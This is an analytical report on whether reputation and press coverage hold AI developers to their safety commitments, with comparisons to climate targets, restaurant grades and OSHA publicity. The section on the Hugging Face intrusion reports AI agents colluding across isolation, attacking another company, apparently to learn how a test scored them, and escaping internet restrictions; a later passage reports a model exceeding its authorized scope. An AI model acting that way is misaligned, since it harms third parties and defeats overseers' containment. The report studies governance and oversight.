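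By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to an industry response in the Duke Chronicle. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King argues that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from non-governmental organizations or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. He says that, according to a federal government report, his work with Lenox directly helped Responsible Care to achieve its promise. This is his own account of his influence, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, criticism of a weak pledge can push an industry towards one that outsiders can check.

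### Missed targets that nobody noticed

Corporate climate targets should be easier to police than most AI promises, because they usually state an amount and a date. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting carbon emissions fell due in 2020. Of these, 88 missed their targets and another 320 (31%) had targets that disappeared, so at most 61% of the companies succeeded.

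Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) describes how Finnair, Finland's national airline, replaced a climate target it had set for 2020. When that year arrived, Finnair's financial statements did not mention the old target. The airline had set two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. AI developers can revise their safety frameworks in a similar way, but the Seoul commitments call for them to publish changes to their approach and the reasons for them.

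Companies that missed their emissions targets drew little reaction. Jiang and colleagues found media coverage of only three of the 88 that missed, and no significant change afterwards in share prices, the tone of press coverage, environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's summary of the research, *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, reports that trading volumes did not change significantly either. It adds that journalists were more likely to report an outcome when the company had disclosed it than to investigate independently. A company that had missed its target could therefore avoid most of the bad publicity by keeping quiet.

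The researchers suggest that low awareness may explain the lack of consequences, so the evidence doesn't show that people would not have cared if they had known. Only three failures were in the news, which leaves almost no way to test what wider coverage would have done.

Companies were rewarded for making promises much more reliably than they were punished for breaking them. Jiang and colleagues found that media sentiment and environmental ratings improved significantly when companies first announced their 2020 targets. A company could get credit immediately and expect little trouble if it missed its target years later. The same could happen with a pause commitment, which brings favourable coverage when a developer publishes it and may not require the developer to give anything up for years.

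Investors were less enthusiastic about emissions targets. *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (2025), a separate working paper by Jiang, Kim and Lu, examined 2,417 announcements and found that share prices tended to fall in response. They fell further when the company's disclosures were more credible, and the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions the most. Investors apparently saw a credible target as a cost and were good at judging which companies meant it. Jiang, Kim and Lu suggest that companies set targets anyway partly because the benefits come later, when climate regulation arrives, and partly because some executives' pay depends on environmental and social goals. There is little reason to expect investors who see a target as a cost to punish a company for dropping it. Likewise, an investor who thinks a pause commitment will cost an AI developer money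 has little reason to object when the developer withdraws it.

AI promises are easier to track than the climate targets of a thousand companies. Only a small number of developers build the most capable models, and outside groups already score them. A broken AI promise therefore has a better chance of reaching the news than Finnair's missing target did.

### Restaurant grades

If inattention is the main problem, a simple public warning should help. Restaurant hygiene grades seem close to an ideal case, because a public inspector checks the kitchen and the customer who might get food poisoning sees a single grade.

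Los Angeles introduced restaurant hygiene grades in 1998. In an influential 2003 study, Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California and estimated that grading had reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) expanded the hospital data, added data on illnesses that doctors must report, and found that the result did not hold up.

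The main problem with the original study was that a salmonella outbreak, the largest in the state's history, hit Southern California in the years before Los Angeles adopted grading. Illnesses then fell sharply across the region in 1998. When Ho and colleagues applied the original test to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit. They also argued that the original study had set up its statistical comparison wrongly and left out a very common cause of food poisoning.

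Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a published reply. They still found a decline relative to central and northern California, but it was not statistically significant when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. The end of a regional outbreak would produce this pattern. Grading in Los Angeles could also have produced it by improving hygiene in neighbouring counties, but the outbreak seems the more plausible explanation. The new evidence does not prove that the grades failed, because Ho and colleagues' improved tests were too weak to detect even a substantial effect.

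Customers seem to respond to a warning they see while choosing what to buy. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study done with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert about poor hygiene reduced them by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second alert. The study measured intentions rather than purchases, but the lower chance of a second alert suggests that some restaurants improved their hygiene.

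Restaurant grades are useful only if the inspections are reliable. The Transparency Policy Project reports some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time, and cites Ho's research on grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. A simple safety grade for AI developers could have the same problem. AI developers also lack much of what made restaurants a promising case, since inspectors can examine a kitchen without relying on the owner's description of it, and diners read the grade to protect themselves.

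The dispute also shows why AI developers' safety records should be judged cautiously. A small number of outbreaks caused the vast majority of the hospital admissions, so a few quiet years could easily look like the result of a successful policy. The disasters that AI safety frameworks are meant to prevent should be much rarer than salmonella outbreaks, so several years without one would be very weak evidence that developers were keeping their promises.

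### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The best evidence that publicity can change companies' behaviour comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), began issuing a press release whenever a violation led to a fine of at least $40,000. It sent the releases to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*.

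The threshold worked much like an experiment, because workplaces with fines just above and just below $40,000 should be similar except that only those above it get a press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff and found that publicizing one facility's violations led other facilities to comply substantially better and have fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. The trade magazine JLC reports that compliance at other facilities improved by 73%.

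Fear of a fine could explain some of the improvement, since nearby employers also learn from a press release that OSHA is inspecting workplaces. But Johnson's evidence suggests that employers complied to avoid costly responses from their own workers. This fits the pattern in the share-price studies, because the people in danger also dealt with the company and could make trouble for it.

Employees may be able to put similar pressure on AI developers, who depend on skilled people whom a rival could hire. But these employees would have to act more from conviction than from self-interest. A factory worker who reads about a dangerous machine at a nearby plant has an obvious reason to ask about the one at work. An AI researcher whose company skips a safety test is in no more danger than anyone else, and may own shares that would lose value if a model came out late.

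OSHA's press releases also reported the findings of an inspector with legal powers. An employer could not easily dismiss them as a misunderstanding, and readers could judge roughly how serious the violation was from the size of the fine. Articles about AI developers often rest on leaks or on gaps in a company's own documents, so the company can dispute them more easily. Johnson's results therefore support publicity combined with inspection more than publicity alone.

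Press releases might have less effect as unions decline and local newspapers struggle, according to an American Economic Association article about the research. Johnson adds that workers at companies such as Google and Starbucks now use social media to publicize bad practices themselves, but he leaves the effect of this to future research. In AI, a national story can reach every developer's staff within hours, so the loss of local newspapers should matter less.

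Johnson (2017), in an earlier draft, separates the effect of bad publicity on the company that receives it from the effect on other companies that want to avoid it. The second effect is easy to miss. If a newspaper reports that an AI developer skipped a test, that developer may change nothing, but a rival may quietly decide to run its own tests on time.

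## Have AI developers kept their published promises?

AI developers have kept many of their promises to publish documents. It is much harder to tell whether they have kept their promises to test and secure their models. The leading companies have weakened their promises to pause. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own policies and from two scorecards, one on the White House commitments up to the end of 2024 and one on safety practices up to mid-2026.

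### The White House commitments in 2024

Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories on thirty yes-or-no indicators, for a total of 480 decisions. Two researchers made each decision independently, with a source and a quotation to support it. The two agreed on 76% of the decisions, and the whole team settled the rest. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or newspaper reports.

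OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple came last with 13%. The average score was 53% (52% in another version of the paper), but results varied widely from one promise to the next.

| What the companies promised | Companies with adequate public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
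| Report which uses their models are unsuitable for | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share safety information with governments | 2 |
| Test for every danger on the White House list | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The perfect score in the top row is weak evidence that reputation keeps companies to their commitments. Wang and colleagues point out that companies already have a market incentive to report what their models can do, because those reports also advertise the models.

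Companies did worst on securing their model weights. The average score was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. These scores do not show that the eleven broke their promise, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Some signatories also largely do not develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

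A zero comes closer to showing that a company broke its promise when the promise was to do something in public. OpenAI, the top scorer, missed the indicators for reporting its model's limitations and suitable uses. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. A company that offers such rewards has good reason to advertise them, because they can't motivate people who don't know about them.

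Some scores are probably too generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The average score for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, but many companies passed only because they made no models that generate either. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%.

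The best-known AI developers scored highest, as one would expect if reputation mattered. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. But Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Apple's low score is also hard to explain by reputation, because few companies have a more valuable name to protect. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, however, which may account for part of its low score.

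All these scores are for the companies' main models at the end of 2024. The companies have since replaced those models and rewritten many of the documents, so readers can infer very little about OpenAI today from its 83% score.

### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies using evidence available up to 3 June 2026. Its staff collected material on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts used it to grade the companies from A to F. Each expert decided how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades.

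Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C (though the institute's text also gives OpenAI a C+), Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

These grades measure safety practice, so a company could fail without breaking a promise, either because it had made none or because the promises it kept were weak. Still, the evidence behind the grades shows a fairly clear breach of the Seoul commitments. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) both signed them, so their safety frameworks were due by February 2025, but neither company had published one by June 2026.

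Reputation should work best against this kind of breach, because the promise was clear, it had a deadline, and anyone could check whether the document existed. Yet more than a year after the deadline, neither company had published its document. Perhaps hardly anyone noticed, as with the emissions targets that companies missed in 2020.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports Mistral's objection that the index penalizes developers of open models, whose customers can download the weights and add the safety controls they need. The objection is reasonable for grades of a developer's own safeguards, but it does not explain Mistral's lack of a framework, since Meta has published one that covers open releases.

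The institute also acknowledges that its index can't easily distinguish poor safety from poor transparency, and that it has to assume that what companies report is true. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer its survey, and these four include all three companies that failed. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and that more than half of them now took part. But the number taking part, five, had not grown since the previous edition, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

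The institute is also an advocate. In February 2026 the institute, for which Cumming writes, launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Axios adds that several members of the grading panel share its concerns about advanced AI. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. A company can reject the prohibition and still keep every promise it has made. These are reasons to give the index's evidence more weight than its grades, but they don't affect the finding about the missing frameworks, which anyone can verify.

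### How the pause commitments changed

According to the index's panel, four developers weakened or dropped their pause commitments: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic's change is the easiest to trace because the company publishes each version of its policy.

Anthropic described the original 2023 policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. By version 2.2, in May 2025, the policy had a detailed procedure. For example, a model needed stricter safeguards, called the ASL-3 Standard, if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological or similar weapon. Anthropic promised that "we will pause training" if a model in training turned out to be as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not ready. As a last resort, it would also withdraw a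 released model that it could not make safe, and delete the weights of one that it could not secure.

Even this promise had gaps. Anthropic's chief executive and another senior employee decided whether the safeguards were good enough, and they could approve temporary substitutes. Anthropic had not yet specified the safeguards for a more dangerous level, at which a model could substantially help a state's weapons programme. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

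Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, changed the default. Anthropic now promises to delay work in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. For now, a model meets that definition if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
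- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case. It will then delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good.

Under its old policy, Anthropic would pause unless a reckless rival gave it a reason to carry on, but the new policy lets it carry on unless its rivals are all well behind or all careful. Neither situation seems likely at present. Amodei says leading American companies are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*), so Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence that nobody was close behind. A single careless competitor at the frontier is enough to rule out the second situation.

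Anthropic added some internal checks. If it decides to go ahead partly because other companies' models pose the same dangers, it must explain in its Risk Report how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees parts of the policy.

Anthropic published the new text and gave its reasons, so it revised its policy rather than breaching it. But Anthropic had also said that the policy helped to satisfy the Seoul commitments, including the promise to stop if the risk stayed above the company's threshold. Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to proceed when the risk from the whole industry is high, on the grounds that its own models add relatively little to it. If Anthropic did so, it would probably break the Seoul promise, unless it had defined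 its threshold in terms of the risk that its own models add.

OpenAI had already adopted a clause about rivals' models in April 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, it lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to those models on three conditions: the overall risk of severe harm must not increase, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other company's. The public acknowledgement is useful because it would give reporters something definite to investigate. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the other two conditions, and the other company's standard may be very low, so OpenAI could remain more careful than that company while being much less careful than it originally promised.

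There is less evidence on Google DeepMind and Meta. One reviewer on the index's panel judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also retreated. The institute adopted this view as one of its main findings.

Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework requires the company to produce a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, when the model reaches a critical capability level. An internal body reviews the case before release. The institute found it unclear who inside the company could stop a release without its executives' agreement. Meta's framework, also from April 2026, still defines a "Critical" level at which continued development could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, but a reviewer complained that the board has no power over release decisions. Both companies still have danger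 thresholds, but critics say they no longer firmly promise to stop when a model crosses one.

### Would a lone pause make anyone safer?

Anthropic argues in its defence that the danger depends on the whole industry. If one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research, and that the world might end up less safe. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen", which means it withdrew the promise before having to decide whether to stop.

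The argument depends heavily on how much safer the world is with Anthropic near the front of AI development. If its safety research and example improve the whole industry, a long pause could do real harm. But every developer can say this about itself, and each has a large financial interest in believing it. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether a developer makes the argument sincerely or because it is convenient.

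The index's panel replied that developers should treat a pause as a red line, whatever their competitors do. If every company will stop only when the others do, they can all carry on even if each would prefer that they all stop. Conditional promises could in principle solve this, since each company's promise gives the others a reason to be careful. But this works only if companies can see what their rivals are doing, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether its own conditions apply. The critics, for their part, have not shown that rivals would follow a company that stopped alone.

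GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, cautiously sides with Anthropic in its assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment that the company will not follow. This argument has a lot of merit, since governments may delay regulation because they believe a promise that the company doesn't intend to keep. But the same reasoning would excuse a company that dropped any expensive promise shortly before it had to act on it.

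GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Meta and Google DeepMind both issued new frameworks within two months of the change, but the timing is only weak evidence that this has happened. OpenAI's clause about rivals was almost a year older than Anthropic's revision, and approaching American and European compliance deadlines gave the companies other reasons to rewrite their frameworks that spring.

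The change did little to hurt Anthropic's standing in the index. One reviewer wrote that its retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, yet Anthropic's framework got the highest grade of the nine, a B-, because the reviewers thought it was the most detailed. A ranking puts limited pressure on companies when the leading ones all weaken the same promise, because the company at the top can still advertise its position.

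The dispute was still going on in October 2026. Nathan Calvin, a critic from the advocacy group Encode, listed the end of Anthropic's unilateral commitments among his reasons for doubting the company. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, Amodei replied with his own list, which included Anthropic's support for a California AI safety law, its aggressive filtering of requests about biology, and its decision to delay a model called Mythos. thezvi accepts that these choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Even if Amodei is right about all of them, they are mostly evidence that Anthropic takes expensive precautions and do not show that it will keep a promise when doing so is expensive.

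The Future of Life Institute reports that by mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all expressed support for having the option to slow down or pause. But they said several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, would have to stop together on terms that each could verify. No company offered to go first, and the proposals did not define what would trigger or end a pause. The theory of reputation predicts this behavior from companies that fear losing their lead.

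### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Although Anthropic had withdrawn the general promise to pause nine months earlier, it announced on 30 November 2026 that it was delaying a model by at least six weeks. It moved the start of pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January. According to Mathur, Amodei said that the company had raised the safety and security standards it had to meet before training could begin. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

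Reports differ on what Anthropic stopped. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A company could pause releases without delaying the training of its next model, or the reverse, and outsiders could check a halted release much more easily than a training delay.

The delay looks much like what version 2.2 required, because Anthropic waited to train a model until its protections were better. But the company chose the new standard itself and set a restart date in advance. Under a commitment tied to a danger threshold, work would stop until the safeguards were adequate. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would be much stronger evidence than the original six weeks, since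 a company can plan a short delay around its other work.

Anthropic had recently listed on the stock market, and its shares were up 8%, according to the same report. A share price can move for many reasons in one day, but this rise is no sign that investors expected a short pause to cost the company much.

The policy may have played a part. Earlier in November, Anthropic had activated part of it, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. This summary is weak evidence for such an important claim, and it does not show that Anthropic has restored its old pause commitment. Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, still has an appendix on commitments relating to competitors.

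### Which promises lasted

Leading developers have kept their promises to publish more reliably than their other promises. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage by each later model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6. Five of the nine companies in the index have published and updated safety frameworks, although the reviewers found many of the thresholds too vague to enforce.

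Anthropic also says it has met one of its new public goals, which was to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who take part in the company's reward programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of reward programmes it ran between April and September. The goal was specific and had a deadline, unlike most safety promises, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had been met.

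Anthropic also retained its promises to its employees in the 2026 revision. For example, its commitment on non-disparagement agreements is the same in versions 2.2 and 3.0. This commitment is easy to keep, and the people it protects would notice immediately if Anthropic broke it.

Developers have often kept their promises to test models, but only in a narrow sense. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work only after the model had been widely used inside the company. That need not break a promise to test a model before its public release, but it leaves the risks of internal use largely unexamined. The institute's reviewers also found that almost no company obtains a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Some outside testers are paid by the developer whose model they examine.

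A developer can narrow a security promise without attracting much attention. In May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote to say that its ASL-3 security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have standing access to the systems that process the model's weights or can request it. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. Perhaps it was, since such insiders are very hard to stop, but a reader who knew only that Anthropic had promised "ASL-3 security" would not have noticed the difference.

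Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also gradually reversed earlier bans on military applications, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic kept two narrower limits, on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model. This is the clearest case in the index of a developer accepting a large loss to keep a published limit.

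Even when a developer limits how customers may use its model, it is hard to verify that they comply. In June 2026, an interviewer asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in an American strike on Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision. If Anthropic cannot see how a customer uses its model, a reporter is unlikely to find out whether that customer has violated the limits.

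## When has press coverage changed what a developer did?

The clearest case of press coverage changing what a developer did came in 2024, when OpenAI released former staff from restrictive exit contracts within a week of an article about the contracts. A year later, newspaper coverage probably made Google publish an overdue safety document sooner. The 2026 cases involve much bigger decisions, including halting training and shelving a release, but the developers had so many reasons to act that it is hard to tell how much difference the coverage made.

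### OpenAI's exit contracts

OpenAI had always presented itself as open about the dangers of its work, so people could reasonably expect its former employees to be free to discuss them, even though it had published no promise about its exit contracts. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that many were not free to do so. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars.

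The story depended on former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently resigned, had said publicly that he had refused to sign the agreement and expected to lose his equity. Very few people would give up that much money to keep the right to criticize the company, and those who signed could not say why they were silent.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized the day after the article appeared. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause, and that staff were already rewriting the paperwork. Vox then published leaked company documents that contained such terms and Altman's signature. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from the ban on criticism, except where both sides had promised not to criticize each other.

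The change seems to have lasted. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, they publicly attacked the company within days, and another former employee wrote a critical essay for The Atlantic. This does not prove that the old terms are gone, since these critics may have refused to sign an agreement, but it would be surprising if so many had spoken out under those terms.

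Altman's claim that a revision was already under way may be true, but a routine revision would probably not have released people who had signed years earlier. Lawyers may also have told OpenAI that courts would not enforce the terms. The story was especially awkward because it broke in the same week that the two leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, complained publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. OpenAI needed its remaining employees to stay, and they had all just learned that the company could threaten their savings, so the story still disciplined OpenAI by damaging its reputation with them.

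The reversal also required little sacrifice from OpenAI, which gave up some control over its critics but did not have to delay a model or forgo any revenue. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether an article could make a developer keep a promise that required either.

### Google's late model card

In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish a report on each significant new model. On 25 March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available to the public without one. Anyone could check that the report was missing, without needing a leak.

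TechCrunch asked Google about the missing model card in early April. Google replied that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. On 9 April, Fortune reported that the omission appeared to violate Google's promises. A week later, Google published a six-page card. Outside experts complained that it contained too little about dangerous abilities, and Google published a fuller version on 28 April, 34 days after the release.

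General availability came in June, so Google published the card about two months earlier than it had said it would. That is the best evidence that the coverage mattered. But Google had also begun charging for a preview version in early April, which made it harder to keep calling the model experimental, and the card may have been almost finished when the articles appeared. Publicity probably led Google to publish the card sooner and perhaps to make it longer, but it's unlikely to be the only reason the card exists.

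The best-known criticism came too late to have influenced this. In August 2025, TIME reported in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* that sixty British parliamentarians had signed an open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to commit to a timetable for its safety reports. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments.

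Google published model cards on launch day for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a few weeks before the lawmakers' letter, and for Gemini 3 Pro that November. Its practice had therefore improved before the letter. The letter may have helped maintain that improvement, but so may the approaching European rules that require such documents.

Similar coverage did not change what OpenAI did that April. The company released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was not at the frontier. The White House promise covered only significant new models, so reporters could dispute OpenAI's answer but not disprove it. Google's excuse, that its model was experimental, would eventually stop applying.

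### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI failed to contain a test of hacking ability. A large group of its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had never explicitly promised that its models would not attack anyone, but the public could expect a company that tests dangerous abilities to keep its tests contained.

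Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack, on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. In late August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and the non-profit Redwood Research published the results of a brief outside investigation. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigators thought the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test would score them.

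OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and news agency reports give the following order of events. GPT-6 Astra was the model OpenAI was then preparing to release.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out that Astra has reached the Critical level for cyber abilities, and pauses internal work on Astra that lacks stronger controls |
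| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training; its largest planned training run stays on hold |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish their reports |
| 28 August | OpenAI lets the largest training run go ahead |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release Astra |
| 20 September | An agent in a training run gets past its internet restrictions |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses other training and testing of its most capable models |
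| 28 September | The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI has shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra |

The most damaging details came out on 26 August, after the first pause had begun. OpenAI went ahead with its largest training run two days later and began to release Astra within another week. These dates do not fit a simple account in which bad press stopped the company.

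Security needs explain the pauses at least as well as publicity does. A company whose agents have broken out of a test has to find the fault before it runs similar tests again, whether or not anyone is watching. This also applies to the September pause if the incident of 20 September caused it, as the Press Trust of India reported from OpenAI's account. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. Publicity is a more plausible motive in that case, because OpenAI had disclosed those incidents only hours before the pause became public.

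OpenAI's own thresholds are another explanation. Its framework calls for a halt at the Critical level, so once OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached it, the company had a reason to stop some of the work. The framework may have worked as intended. But OpenAI decides for itself when a model might be Critical, and it made this judgement three weeks after the whole industry had learned about the attack, when announcing that its next model was nothing to worry about would have been embarrassing.

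OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was probably the most expensive. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope, meaning it sometimes did things its users had not permitted. OpenAI made the decision before the *Wall Street Journal* revealed it, so no article about this model can have caused it, but fear of future coverage may have contributed. After July, OpenAI could hardly have released a model with this flaw and then claimed that nobody could have foreseen the damage.

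British academics welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but several were uneasy about how OpenAI had reached it. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted independent oversight, so that such decisions would not depend on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's thought OpenAI was right to hold back the model, but noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether OpenAI had applied a strict standard or narrowly avoided a disaster.

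OpenAI also had legal reasons to pause. Breaking into another company's systems can lead to claims for damages and criminal charges, and by September federal and congressional investigators were looking into OpenAI. In November, California sued the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawyer who foresaw such a case would have recommended a pause on legal grounds alone.

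The reports of 26 August are better evidence of reputational pressure than the pauses. OpenAI could have repaired the fault without inviting METR and Redwood in or letting them publish how many agents took part. Fear of lawsuits would normally make a company say less, because a detailed account helps the people suing it. OpenAI most likely let outsiders investigate because it wanted people to believe its explanation and knew that its own word would not be enough.

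### The pledge to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and committed his company to giving third-party evaluators staff-like access inside it. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do the same. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, describes Altman's pledge as a response to the safety concerns that followed the summer's attacks. An Anthropic researcher had also resigned with dire warnings, which drew lawmakers' attention to the subject.

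Altman had pledged "employee-like access", but evaluators and developers still had to negotiate what that meant. Ten days after the pledge, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles it wanted assessors to work to. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the principles was that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor published them.

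In mid-October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Days later, Anthropic announced fairly generous terms for METR. It is unclear whether the Reuters report influenced those terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with the talks, who said only that Anthropic had recently become more open, and that change may have come before the Reuters report. METR had also published its own proposals the day before the announcement, including private interviews with staff and openness about redactions.

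OpenAI took longer, announcing its pilot with four evaluators on 16 November, about nine weeks after Altman's pledge. The terms that have become public are much narrower than Anthropic's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with offices and company hardware | Six people for four months | A team that OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
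| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts, and safety documents |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |

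Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* openly acknowledges these limits, saying that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce takes no payment for the work and will report which of its requests for access OpenAI refused. It negotiated the access itself and has no obvious reason to understate it, so this part of the pilot does not meet Altman's description.

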